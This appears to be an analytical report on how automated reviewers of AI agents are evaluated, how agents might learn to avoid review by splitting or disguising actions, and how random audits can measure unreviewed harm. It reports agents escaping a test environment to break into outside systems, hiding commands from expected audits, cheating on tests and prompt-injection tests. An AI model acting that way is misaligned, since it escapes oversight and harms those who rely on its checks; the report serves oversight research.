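| Anthropic: 52 real overreaching actions | 17% missed | Employees who denied the action, or people who flagged it later |
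| Anthropic: 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | 0.4% wrongly blocked | Ordinary use, with no published account of how anyone judged the blocked actions |
| Anthropic: 1,000 attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed | Synthetic cases, harmful by design |
| Trębacz and colleagues: requests from March 2026 | 99.1% accepted | Users who had approved them |
| Trębacz and colleagues: overreaching actions | 90.3% denied | Synthetic cases, harmful by design |
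| Anthropic: sessions from May and June 2026 | Serious harm in 6.3% (manual) and 2.4% (auto mode) | A safety pipeline chose the sessions and a model graded them |

The 52 overreaching actions are the most realistic cases, because agents attempted them in real sessions. The check missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The true rate may also be higher than the measured one, because Anthropic tuned the first pass of the check on the same set.

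Anthropic also accepted more misses in return for fewer mistaken blocks. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second pass cut the mistaken blocks to about 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

The set of 52 includes only actions that somebody noticed, so the check's 17% miss rate may not hold for actions nobody noticed. Suppose agents overreach 100 times and employees notice 40 of these. If the other 60 look ordinary to both people and models, the check might miss 17% of the 40 but 40% of the 60, or about 31 in all. If employees overlooked the 60 only because they were tired, the check might do just as well on those, and 17% would be about right.

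The experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides some evidence for the more worrying possibility. The check missed 12% of the dangerous commands that testers approved, compared with 4% of those they rejected. It still caught most of what people missed, but a test built only from harm that people noticed would have understated its miss rate on those commands by a factor of about three.

Trębacz and colleagues rightly list OpenAI's 99.1% under usability, though it could be mistaken for a measure of accuracy. It is the share of requests approved by users inside the company that Auto-review would also have approved, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The other 0.9% could be needless denials or dangerous requests that users should have refused. Requests that users had refused would test safety better, though they would share the weakness of Anthropic's 52.

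Both companies use synthetic cases for dangers that are too rare to collect. Harm in these cases counts even if nobody notices it, but the results depend on what the designers thought of and what they decided to call dangerous. OpenAI tested Auto-review on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. Auto-review denied 99.3% of cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads of data. The figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included. OpenAI says that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block and that its researchers often agreed. That may well be right, but the miss rate was 0.7% or 9.8% depending on which cases were included.

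Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% in a retest after Anthropic strengthened it. Some of the retest attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the check to known attacks. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

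Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injections against agents running in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is limited evidence for the classifier, because the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the result. With no permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The test is more informative about Auto-review, which cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the Auto-review result may already be out of date.

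### Comparing flagged sessions

The comparison of 6.3% with 2.4% comes closest to showing that auto mode reduces harm in real use. It covers only accounts whose owners agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The gap between the two modes appeared at every level of severity.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, though, and a user deciding between the modes needs to know the chance of harm in any session. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the pipeline flagged. With invented totals, the same two percentages can point in the opposite direction:

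| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 120 (2.4%) |

Here auto mode has the lower percentage but nearly twice as much known harm. If the pipeline had flagged 1,000 sessions in each mode, 24 would have been harmful in auto mode and 63 in the other.

The second case may be closer to the truth. If the pipeline flags dangerous attempts, and agents make them equally often in both modes, then a lower percentage means auto mode stopped more of them before they did damage. But people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also omits any harm the pipeline failed to flag, because the grader reads only flagged sessions.

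### What ordinary unreviewed actions could show

None of these figures comes from careful human review of a random sample of the actions that went ahead. Without one, even an accurate miss rate can't show how much harm gets through:

harm let through = actions checked × harmful share × miss rate

Assuming Anthropic's check misses 17% of harmful actions, the number that get through depends on how common they are. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an average of 17 harmful actions get through for every 100,000 checked. If one in 100,000 is harmful, about one gets through for every 600,000 checked. An organisation might reasonably accept the second result for work where it would reject the first, but the published tests don't show which is closer to the truth.

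Counting denials doesn't help much, because in both cases the check would wrongly block about 400 actions, far more than the harmful actions it stopped. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Vorwerck describes as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. That may be true, but if the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial. Gusto could therefore see the same figure even if its agents never tried anything dangerous. Someone would have to read the denied actions to find out, and read some of the allowed ones to learn what the check had missed.

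Anthropic used its 10,000 employee actions to measure mistaken blocks. If competent reviewers had also examined a random sample of the actions that the check allowed, they could have estimated how much harm remained in ordinary work at one company. A complete sample would also include actions that never reach an automated reviewer, such as the 9,280 inside the Codex sandbox and the edits that Claude Code makes within a project folder.

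For now, the evidence supports using an automated reviewer in place of no review, and probably in place of a person who approves by reflex. The evidence for replacing someone who reads carefully is much weaker. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it had tested, but the comparison was with how people typically respond to prompts. In March, its engineers had called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action with care.

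Trębacz and colleagues similarly caution that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Human and automated testers both found cases where it approved commands it should not have. OpenAI continues to run such tests and to track denials, delays and users' overrides. The company also says Auto-review isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides what it is trying to do, and recommends other safeguards for that, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

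## Could an agent learn to avoid review instead of behaving better?

An agent can learn to avoid review without intending to hide anything. Suppose a customer service agent may issue refunds of up to $500 but must ask a person about anything larger. After an update, it starts to pay $800 claims as two refunds of $400. Approval requests fall, and reviewers stop fewer bad claims because they no longer see them. The organisation loses the same money whether the new version is deliberately evading the limit or was trained on many split payments that went through without trouble.

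Avoidance here means a change in how the agent works that makes its harmful actions less likely to reach a reviewer but no less common. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent, which is hard to establish. An organisation can detect that an agent is splitting refunds, for example, without knowing why.

### Three routes to avoidance

An agent could learn to avoid review most directly through training that penalises escalation. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to repeat whatever earned a high score. If a developer subtracts points each time the agent stops for a person, the agent becomes more likely to do whatever prevents the stop, whether that is working more carefully or splitting a refund into smaller ones to avoid review. A developer can also create this penalty by accident. If nobody answers an escalated request in time and the training system counts the task as a failure,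 the agent loses points for having asked.

An organisation that never trains a model can still end up with an agent that avoids review, through how it chooses between versions. Suppose a team tries ten prompts and keeps the one that produces the fewest escalations. That prompt may make the agent more careful or just less inclined to ask, and the team can't tell which if it compared only the number of escalations. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) makes the same point about AI companies, which select among models whenever they decide which version to release. The paper also concludes, from a mathematical model and earlier experiments, that penalising the misbehaviour a monitor detects can lead a model to continue it in ways the monitor misses.

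The agent can also avoid review without changing its behavior if people change the check. Suppose that each month a team loosens the rule that caused the most approval requests. A slightly risky habit that the agent repeats all day will cause many requests, so the team will exempt it early. A check that scores how unusual an action is, as part of U.S. Bank's software did, could stop flagging the habit without anyone deciding to exempt it. If engineers keep retraining the check on the agent's record, a frequent habit stops looking unusual.

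### When avoiding review pays

A small model shows what decides between avoidance and improvement. Suppose the usual way of doing a task includes an action that the check would flag. The agent has three options:

- It can ask, by taking the action in its usual form and waiting for a reviewer. This is worth pv − c.
- It can take the same action in a form that the check doesn't flag. This is worth v − m − qL.
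- It can do the task in a safer way that needs no review. This is worth s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Worth of completing the task in the usual way | 10 |
| p | Chance that the reviewer approves | 0.95 |
| c | Cost of asking, such as delay or a penalty in training | 1 |
| m | Extra effort of using the unflagged form | 1 |
| q | Chance that a random audit examines the unflagged action | varies |
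| L | Loss to the agent if the audit finds it | 50 |
| s | Worth of the safer course | 7 |

"Worth" means the score that training rewards or that people use to choose between versions of the agent, so the model needs no assumption about what the agent wants. It does assume that an auditor who examines the action always recognises that it should have gone to a reviewer.

Asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, and the safer course is worth 7. With no audits, the unflagged form is worth 9, the most of the three. If auditors examine 5% of unreviewed actions, the unflagged form is worth only 6.5, and asking becomes the best option.

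Now suppose the organisation wants fewer escalations and raises the cost of asking from 1 to 3. Asking is then worth 6.5.

| Audit probability (q) | Unflagged form | Safer course | Best option when asking is worth 8.5 | Best option when asking is worth 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 7 | Unflagged form | Unflagged form |
| 2% | 8 | 7 | Ask | Unflagged form |
| 5% | 6.5 | 7 | Ask | Safer course |

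With audits at either 2% or 5%, the penalty for escalating stops the agent from asking, and the review rate falls by the same amount in both cases. At 5%, the agent switches to the safer course, as the organisation hoped. At 2%, it switches to the unflagged form, so the penalty makes things worse.

The penalty for asking, c, appears only in the value of asking, so raising it never changes the choice between the unflagged form and the safer course. The nature of the work fixes v, m and s, so only qL affects that choice. The two are equally good when 10 − 1 − 50q = 7, which gives q = 4%.

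Nobody knows these values for a real agent, so 4% isn't a recommended audit rate. It also assumes that auditors recognise every action they should object to. If they recognise only three in four, the break-even rate rises to 5.3%, and if they recognise one in four, it rises to 16%.

An audit deters only if it has consequences for the agent. Most deployed agents don't learn from each action, so someone has to use the findings when training the next version or choosing between prompts. Otherwise L is zero, and auditing every action would not change the agent's choice, although it would still measure the harm.

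The organisation can also change the other terms. It can raise m by making an unflagged form harder to find, with a check that reads the contents of scripts or adds up refunds to the same customer. It can raise s by making the safer course easier. For example, a delete command that keeps a backup for 30 days may be almost as useful to the agent as permanent deletion. If the safer course were worth more than 9, the agent would choose it even with no audits and no penalty for asking.

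### Firms and officials who stay below the line

People often respond to a threshold for scrutiny by staying just below it. In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms above and below that line face the same taxes and rules, but the unit has more auditors per taxpayer. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that more firms reported revenue just below the line than a smooth distribution of firm sizes would produce.

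The working-paper version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), covers 1995 to 2007 and estimates that firms responding to the line cut their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6%. After allowing for firms that would have found it hard to adjust, the estimated reduction for firms that did adjust is between €276,000 and €520,000.

A firm could stay below €6 million by selling less or by hiding sales, and its reported revenue would look the same. To tell these apart, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at the firms' costs. If firms had only cut production, both materials and wages should have risen as a share of revenue at the threshold. The wage share did rise, but the materials share dropped sharply. That is consistent with firms below the threshold under-reporting sales and wages and overstating purchases, so at least part of the response was evasion.

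The bunching was stronger in industries whose sales leave more of a paper trail, such as heavy manufacturing, than in shops and restaurants. Auditors can find more there, so firms have more to gain by avoiding them. In the model's terms, a higher cost of being reviewed led to more avoidance.

Public officials do something similar with contracts. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose in advance which companies could compete for contracts below certain values. They compared contract values before and after the reform to separate the effect of the new thresholds from any older habit of pricing contracts at those amounts, as an earlier version, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, explains. Construction and service contracts bunched just below the thresholds, as did goods contracts to a lesser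 degree. Among the manipulated contracts, the chance that the winning company could hide its owners tripled.

The officials who set these values also gained freedom from the lighter rules. A team that deploys an agent could be in the same position. If its manager wants fewer approvals, staff may split a large payment into smaller tasks before the agent receives it.

An organisation can look for bunching in its own records by plotting refund amounts before and after it introduced a $500 limit. A new peak just below $500 would be good reason to investigate. This method works only for numeric limits. If an agent starts putting commands in scripts that the check doesn't read, there are no amounts or scores to cluster below a limit. The split refunds of $400 could also escape notice if the organisation looked only at amounts between $450 and $500.

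Spanish firms know their threshold and why they want to stay below it, whereas an agent may have no information about its own. This weakens the comparison, but the same pattern could still appear, because training and selection can favour ways of acting that avoid review even if nothing in the agent represents the threshold.

### Learning from people who adapt

An organisation can mislead itself by learning only from the cases it selected, as the previous sections described. The problem gets harder if the cases also change in response to the selection rule. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies the two problems together. The name comes from a learning problem in which someone sorts apples and finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it, so they learn nothing from the apples they reject.

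Their main examples are lending and hiring. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and applicants can improve their credit score a little without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose the lender wants to accept people with a true score of at least 600, and anyone can add up to 20 points. The method then works roughly like this:

1. The lender sets the bar at 620, so that nobody with a true score below 600 can reach it.
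2. Applicants with true scores between 600 and 619 raise them to exactly 620.
3. Applicants who show more than 620 would have been accepted anyway, so the lender can assume that they changed nothing.
4. The lender updates its estimates using only the applicants above 620.

Leaving out the applicants at 620 matters because some of their scores are false. Harris and colleagues show that if a constant fraction of the data is falsified like this, the standard estimate stays wrong however much data the lender collects. With their method, the total loss compared with the best rule for honest applicants grows roughly with the square root of the number of applicants, so the average loss per applicant roughly halves when the number of applicants quadruples. The guarantee gets much weaker as the number of features grows, because fewer applicants clear the raised bar without adjusting.

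The problem is worse with agents than with borrowers. A borrower adjusts to get accepted, and the lender sees the outcome of the loans it accepts, so it at least finds out when a misleading applicant fails to repay. When an agent adjusts to avoid escalation, its actions go unreviewed, so the organisation never learns that the adjustment was harmful.

The method also needs a known limit on how far people can adjust. Twenty points may be a fair guess for a credit score, but an agent that writes code can achieve the same result in many different forms. Another method in the paper suits agents better. The lender first accepts everyone, so applicants have no reason to adjust and all the data are reliable. A random audit has the same advantage because an action's form doesn't affect its chance of selection.

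### Two early warnings from reinforcement learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, describes an early version of this problem. A robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside, which earns more reward. But it rains half the time, and then a person switches the robot off and takes it back inside. If the robot learns from those interrupted trips as it does from any other experience, it comes to favour sorting, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

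Orseau and Armstrong showed that whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a common method, estimates an action's value from the best choice available afterwards, and under suitable conditions interruptions don't distort what the agent learns in the long run. Sarsa uses what actually happened next, including the interruption, so it needs a small change to prevent that distortion. Developers who train agents on tasks with human approval must make a similar choice about how to score a task that a person stopped.

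A year later, Jan Leike and colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments. In the "absent supervisor" test, an agent must reach a goal and can take a shortcut that its designers don't want it to use, whether or not a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the rounds and punishes the agent for taking the shortcut. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, and agents trained with standard learning algorithms took the shortcut when the supervisor was away because the reward favoured it.

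Both studies show that ordinary reward maximisation is enough to produce avoidance in a simple setting, though neither involved a language model or an agent doing office work. The second also shows why audits should be hard to predict, since an agent that could tell which actions a person would examine could behave well only on those.

### How readily agents ask for help

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that optimising a programming agent to complete tasks creates the same pressure, "to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome". This is one reason they gave the approval decision to a separate agent. They monitor for attempts by Codex to game that reviewer, but they don't report how often these occur. In more than half of cases, Codex continues after a denial and finds an acceptable solution. Someone has to check that the solution is safer, since a new form of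 the same action could also get past the reviewer.

Several studies have measured how readily agents ask people for information. Asking for information differs from asking permission for a risky action, but a target for fewer interruptions would discourage both.

Agents already tend to ask too little. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated person about each one, but it had to notice the gap first. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the details, but 39% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5% and asked about only 14% of the missing details. The results for programming tasks were even worse. AI companies have since released stronger models, which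 may ask better questions.

Lack of awareness doesn't explain all of these failures. In 45% of one group of Claude's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each useful question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. With those rewards alone, a model would score highest by never asking if fewer than a quarter of its questions were useful. They therefore added a final reward based on the share of missing details the model had found, and a model that found none got no final reward. The trained model asked more precise questions, found more of the missing details and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved at programming tasks, and one trained only on programming tasks improved at database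 tasks.

A model that rarely asks for clarification can look as if it has learned to avoid asking when it hasn't. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a small model to answer questions about financial tables, some of which left out a detail such as the year. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous questions. With additional rewards for asking at the right time and for getting useful replies, it asked on 87.3%, and its answers improved. But before this stage of training it had asked about none of them, so rewarding correct answers slightly increased how often it asked. The study shows that task rewards can fail to teach a model to ask, not that they teach it to avoid asking. The additional rewards also made the model ask unnecessarily more often, on 26% of the clear questions, up from 3.5%.

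### Putting a price on questions

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, tested something very close to a penalty for escalation. They trained a model, Gemma 2 9B, with this score:

score = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and α is the penalty for each clarifying question. The model receives the penalties with each request. On a set of general knowledge questions, many of them ambiguous, the trained model asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43% at a penalty of 2 and 18% at a penalty of 20.

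With a penalty of 20 points per question, a question is worth asking only if it raises expected accuracy by more than 20 points. Suppose the model would score 50 on average by guessing what a user means and 65, before the penalty, by asking. It should ask when the penalty is 2 and guess when it is 20, even though the requests are equally ambiguous in both cases. An organisation that saw only the fall from 55% to 18% might think the agent had become better at understanding people.

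The same study also supports training agents to ask less, since removing pointless questions did no visible harm. Before training, the model asked for clarification in 65% of conversations even when the request was clear. Training cut this to 26% on average across the different penalties for asking, while accuracy rose from 33 to 41. Most of that gain probably came from learning the expected answer format, because a model trained to answer directly scored almost 40.

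Telling a model about the penalty for asking, without training it on that penalty, was less reliable. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 20, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often (from 24% to 50% of conversations), while Gemini 3 Flash asked less often (from 34% to 22%). A team that adds "only ask when necessary" to a prompt should therefore check how the instruction changes the agent's behavior.

### Choosing a model that seldom escalates

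An organisation that compares models by their escalation rate may end up with the boldest one. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. The researchers usually told the model how accurate a simple rule had been in similar cases. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

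The accuracy at which GPT-5-mini would escalate half the time was 53%, so it usually acted even when its prediction was little better than chance. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, it was 91%. Two other models would have escalated more than half the time even at accuracies close to 100%. The models' average accuracy varied far less, from 75% to 80%, so a low escalation rate was weak evidence of good decisions.

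Whether a model escalates too much depends on the cost of mistakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent with an accurate sense of its own reliability should escalate when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of an escalation / cost of a mistake)

If a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, an agent should act without escalating only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. By that standard, GPT-5-nano escalates too often. If a mistake is ten times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and GPT-5-nano escalates about as often as it should. GPT-5-mini escalates too rarely in both cases. Reducing escalations could therefore improve one model and make another more dangerous.

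Training can teach the rule directly. After practising on worked examples that compared the two costs, another small model made the right choice almost every time, including on a type of decision left out of its training. But its prompt included the accuracy figure, and when the researchers removed it, the model made up its own figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. Agents doing real work rarely receive a reliable estimate of their own accuracy.

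### When better behaviour means more escalation

The review rate can also rise because an agent is behaving better. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems whose faulty tests could reject a correct solution. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code or by editing the tests. Gomez varied whether the agent had a written policy against cheating and a tool for reporting problems to an independent authority.

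| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A short instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% |

Agents given both measures solved about as many problems as agents given neither. In 98.7% of the runs where an agent reported a problem, it didn't cheat. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed a report in 53% of its runs with both measures. An organisation with a target for fewer escalations would have counted each of those reports as a failure, and might then have removed the reporting tool or chosen a model that used it less.

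Gomez tested only nine problems. The study also left out six models that had cheated too rarely in a first trial, so 23.6% overstates cheating among models in general. With both the policy and the tool in place, all the remaining cheating came from two Gemini models. One of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more with only the policy or only the tool than with neither. The agents cost no more to run, but Gomez didn't count the time people would spend reading reports.

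An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what can happen when agents have no good way to report a problem. As Hochberg recounts, the company was testing whether its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for solutions to the test's tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI's analysis, which Gomez cites, lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the contributing patterns. The company plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely.

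Some of those agents also tried to disguise commands they had run because they mistakenly believed the benchmark's scorer would audit their transcripts. Agents can therefore try to avoid scrutiny they expect. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Hochberg cautions that the incident doesn't establish that training against a monitor caused the behavior.

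Neither the incident nor any of these studies shows an agent in ordinary use learning to avoid review because its operator wanted a lower review rate. Berant and colleagues come closest, but they penalized their model for asking questions in a laboratory, and it had no reviewer to avoid. The concern is based on the incentives and these partial results.

### Telling better behaviour from avoidance

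As the first section showed, an agent that has become safer can leave the same review record as one that now causes harm in ways that don't get flagged. The two agents differ only in how often their unreviewed actions cause harm.

To tell whether an agent is behaving better or avoiding review, people can examine random samples of unreviewed actions from before and after the change. The harm rate in a large enough sample should fall if the agent is behaving better. It should stay the same or rise if the agent is avoiding review, because the unreviewed actions now include harmful ones that would previously have reached a reviewer.

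A rise shows that review is missing more harm, but the agent may not have changed. A higher threshold or riskier tasks could also explain it, so the organisation still has to compare similar tasks and rerun its old settings. If the old settings would also have missed the harmful actions, the harm has probably taken a new form.

Reviewers can also miss harm in an unfamiliar form. In the first section's example, avoidance raised the true rate from 0.44% to 0.74%. If reviewers recognised 75% of harmful actions in the first sample but only 40% after the agent started using scripts, they would report a fall from 0.33% to 0.29%, and avoidance would look like improvement. Auditors should therefore examine what an action did as well as how the check classified it. For the refund agent, this means adding up all the payments on a claim.

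The organisation also needs to keep part of the sample out of training and out of decisions about which version to use. Using audit findings for these purposes deters misbehaviour, but it also creates pressure to do well on whatever the auditors notice. Hochberg proposes a similar separation, in which developers compare the monitor they train against with an independent one that they don't use for training or for choosing a version. If the first monitor starts flagging fewer problems but the second does not, the model may be concealing them.

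Before deployment, a developer could test whether penalising escalation teaches an agent to avoid review. It would train two copies of the agent, one with the penalty and one without, and give both the same tasks in an environment where people examine every action. If the penalised copy escalated less but did as much harm as the other, it would have learned to avoid review. If it also did less harm, the lower review rate would reflect a real improvement in its behaviour.

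## How can a random sample show what happens in unreviewed cases?

Past overrides provide no evidence about actions that had no chance of review, but a random audit gives every action a chance. If an organisation randomly picks 300 of last week's 9,800 unreviewed actions, their risk scores don't affect which ones it picks, so harm should be about as common in the sample as in the rest. Random variation will still make the sample differ a little, but the organisation can calculate how large that error is likely to be.

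Random sampling works only if every unreviewed action could be selected and someone examines every action that is. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026), a study of what audits of AI agents can establish, acknowledges that its statistical monitor can't detect undeclared bias in the selection or a group of cases missing from the data. If commands inside a sandbox never enter the log, for example, a random sample of the log provides no information about them. Skipping selected cases also makes the harm rate uncertain. Suppose auditors sample 300 actions and find two harmful ones, but run out of time to read the 20 longest transcripts. The sample's harm rate could be anywhere from 0.7%, if all 20 were harmless, to 7.3%, if all 20 were harmful.

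### Weighting each find

The agent in the earlier example takes 10,000 actions a week. After the organisation stopped reviewing band B, 9,800 of those actions went unreviewed. Band B had 800 of them, of which 16 were harmful, and band C had 9,000, of which 45 were harmful. We assume for now that auditors recognise every harmful action they see.

The two bands don't need the same audit rate. Suppose auditors examine 200 actions in band B (one in four) and 1,000 in band C (one in nine). On average they find four harmful actions in B and five in C. Each find in B represents four harmful actions, and each find in C represents nine:

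estimated harmful actions = (4 finds × 4) + (5 finds × 9) = 61

This is the true number. The general rule, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, is to divide each find by its chance of selection and add up the results:

estimated total = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over all harmful actions found

Without the weights, the estimated harm rate from nine finds in 1,200 audits would be 0.75% instead of 0.62%, because the sample over-represents the riskier band. The organisation can calculate the weights because it set and recorded each case's chance of being audited. Similar reweighting failed for the scripts that suspicious users had sent for review, since nobody knew what had made those users suspicious.

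The estimate is right on average but varies from week to week. With this design, it would land between about 41 and 81 in roughly two weeks out of three. A plain random sample of 1,200 would be almost as precise, so the main benefit of auditing the bands at different rates here is a separate figure for each band. If harm in band C triples, the audit would find an average of 15 cases there instead of five, while the average for band B would stay at four, so the organisation can tell where the problem is.

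### How many audits are enough?

Suppose 300 audits find no harm at all. If the true harm rate is p, the chance that one randomly chosen action is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that all 300 are harmless is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

The organisation can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When a reasonably large sample finds no harmful actions, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits. A clean sample of 300 gives only modest reassurance, because 1% of 9,800 is 98 harmful actions a week, more than the example contains even after the organisation dropped band B.

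Smaller samples establish very little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of an AI agent on business tasks such as renewing contracts and sorting incident reports. When the agent did no damage in eight runs of a task, the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate still reached 36.9%. After 16 runs without damage, it reached 20.6%. These intervals allow for error at both ends, so their upper limits are a little higher than the formula above would give. On one task, the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, eight runs would miss the problem about a third of the time.

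A team planning an audit may instead want to know how many actions it must examine to find at least one harmful one. For a true rate of 0.5% and a 95% chance of success, the number n must satisfy:

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 = 597.6

This requires 598 audits if the auditors never miss a harmful action. If they catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, each audit has a 0.005 × 0.136 = 0.00068 probability of finding one, and the number of audits required rises to about 4,400. With the same auditors, 300 clean audits would put the limit at about 7% instead of 1%.

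### Why one week settles little

When harm in band C triples, the harm rate among the 9,800 unreviewed actions rises from 0.62% to 1.54%. These are the average numbers of harmful actions that error-free auditors would find in a random sample:

| | Harm rate | 300 audits | 1,200 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.62% | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| After the change | 1.54% | 4.6 | 18.5 |

With 300 audits, finding exactly three harmful actions is about equally likely in a week before the change (17%) and a week after it (16%). If the organisation raised the alarm only when it found five or more, it would have a false alarm in about 4% of ordinary weeks and would miss the tripling in about half of the weeks after the change.

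With 1,200 audits a week and an alarm at 13, false alarms fall to about 3% of ordinary weeks, and the organisation detects the change in its first week about 94% of the time. However, 1,200 audits is more work than the 1,000 reviews people did before the organisation dropped band B. Adding up four weeks of 300 audits gives nearly the same power with a quarter of the weekly work, but it delays detection. The agent takes about 90 additional harmful actions each week, or 360 by the time the four-week total is in.

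With weekly checks, a 4% false alarm rate produces about two false alarms a year. A second problem is that a team that may stop testing whenever the numbers look good will tend to stop after a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second problem with a method that sets an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The limit remains valid however often developers check it and whenever they decide to stop. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a standard estimate adjusted for repeated checking. The guarantee covers a fixed agent and a known mix of tasks, so it suits testing before release better than monitoring an agent whose behaviour may change.

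### Planted cases and second reviews

Auditors miss harmful actions, as other reviewers do. If they catch only a quarter of them, as the reviewers in band B did, they will find only as many in 1,200 audits as they would in 300 error-free ones. To correct for this, an organisation has to measure the auditors' catch rate, for example by planting test cases in the audit queue and counting how many the auditors reject.

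For years, airports have tested screeners by projecting stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners who miss too many have to retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats.

Planted threats may be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with planted threats. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well on planted threats and still miss real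 threats.

The bags suggest that placing the planted case in a realistic setting could help. For an agent, this could mean taking a real incident, changing the names and files, and inserting it with the full record of the work around it. The organisation can also ask auditors to mark the actions they think were planted. If they guess much better than chance, their catch rate on those cases is probably inflated. Realistic cases aren't necessarily representative, though. A set made from past incidents contains only harm that somebody noticed, and auditors might do much worse on new forms of harm.

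Planted cases also change how well reviewers perform. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters and mixed in extra trials with a known target, followed by feedback. In one experiment, the share of ordinary targets the students found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. But in another, where every extra trial contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Planting dangerous deletions might therefore make auditors more alert to deletions without helping them notice leaked customer data. That would still improve safety, but the auditors' results on planted deletions would overstate how well they catch other problems.

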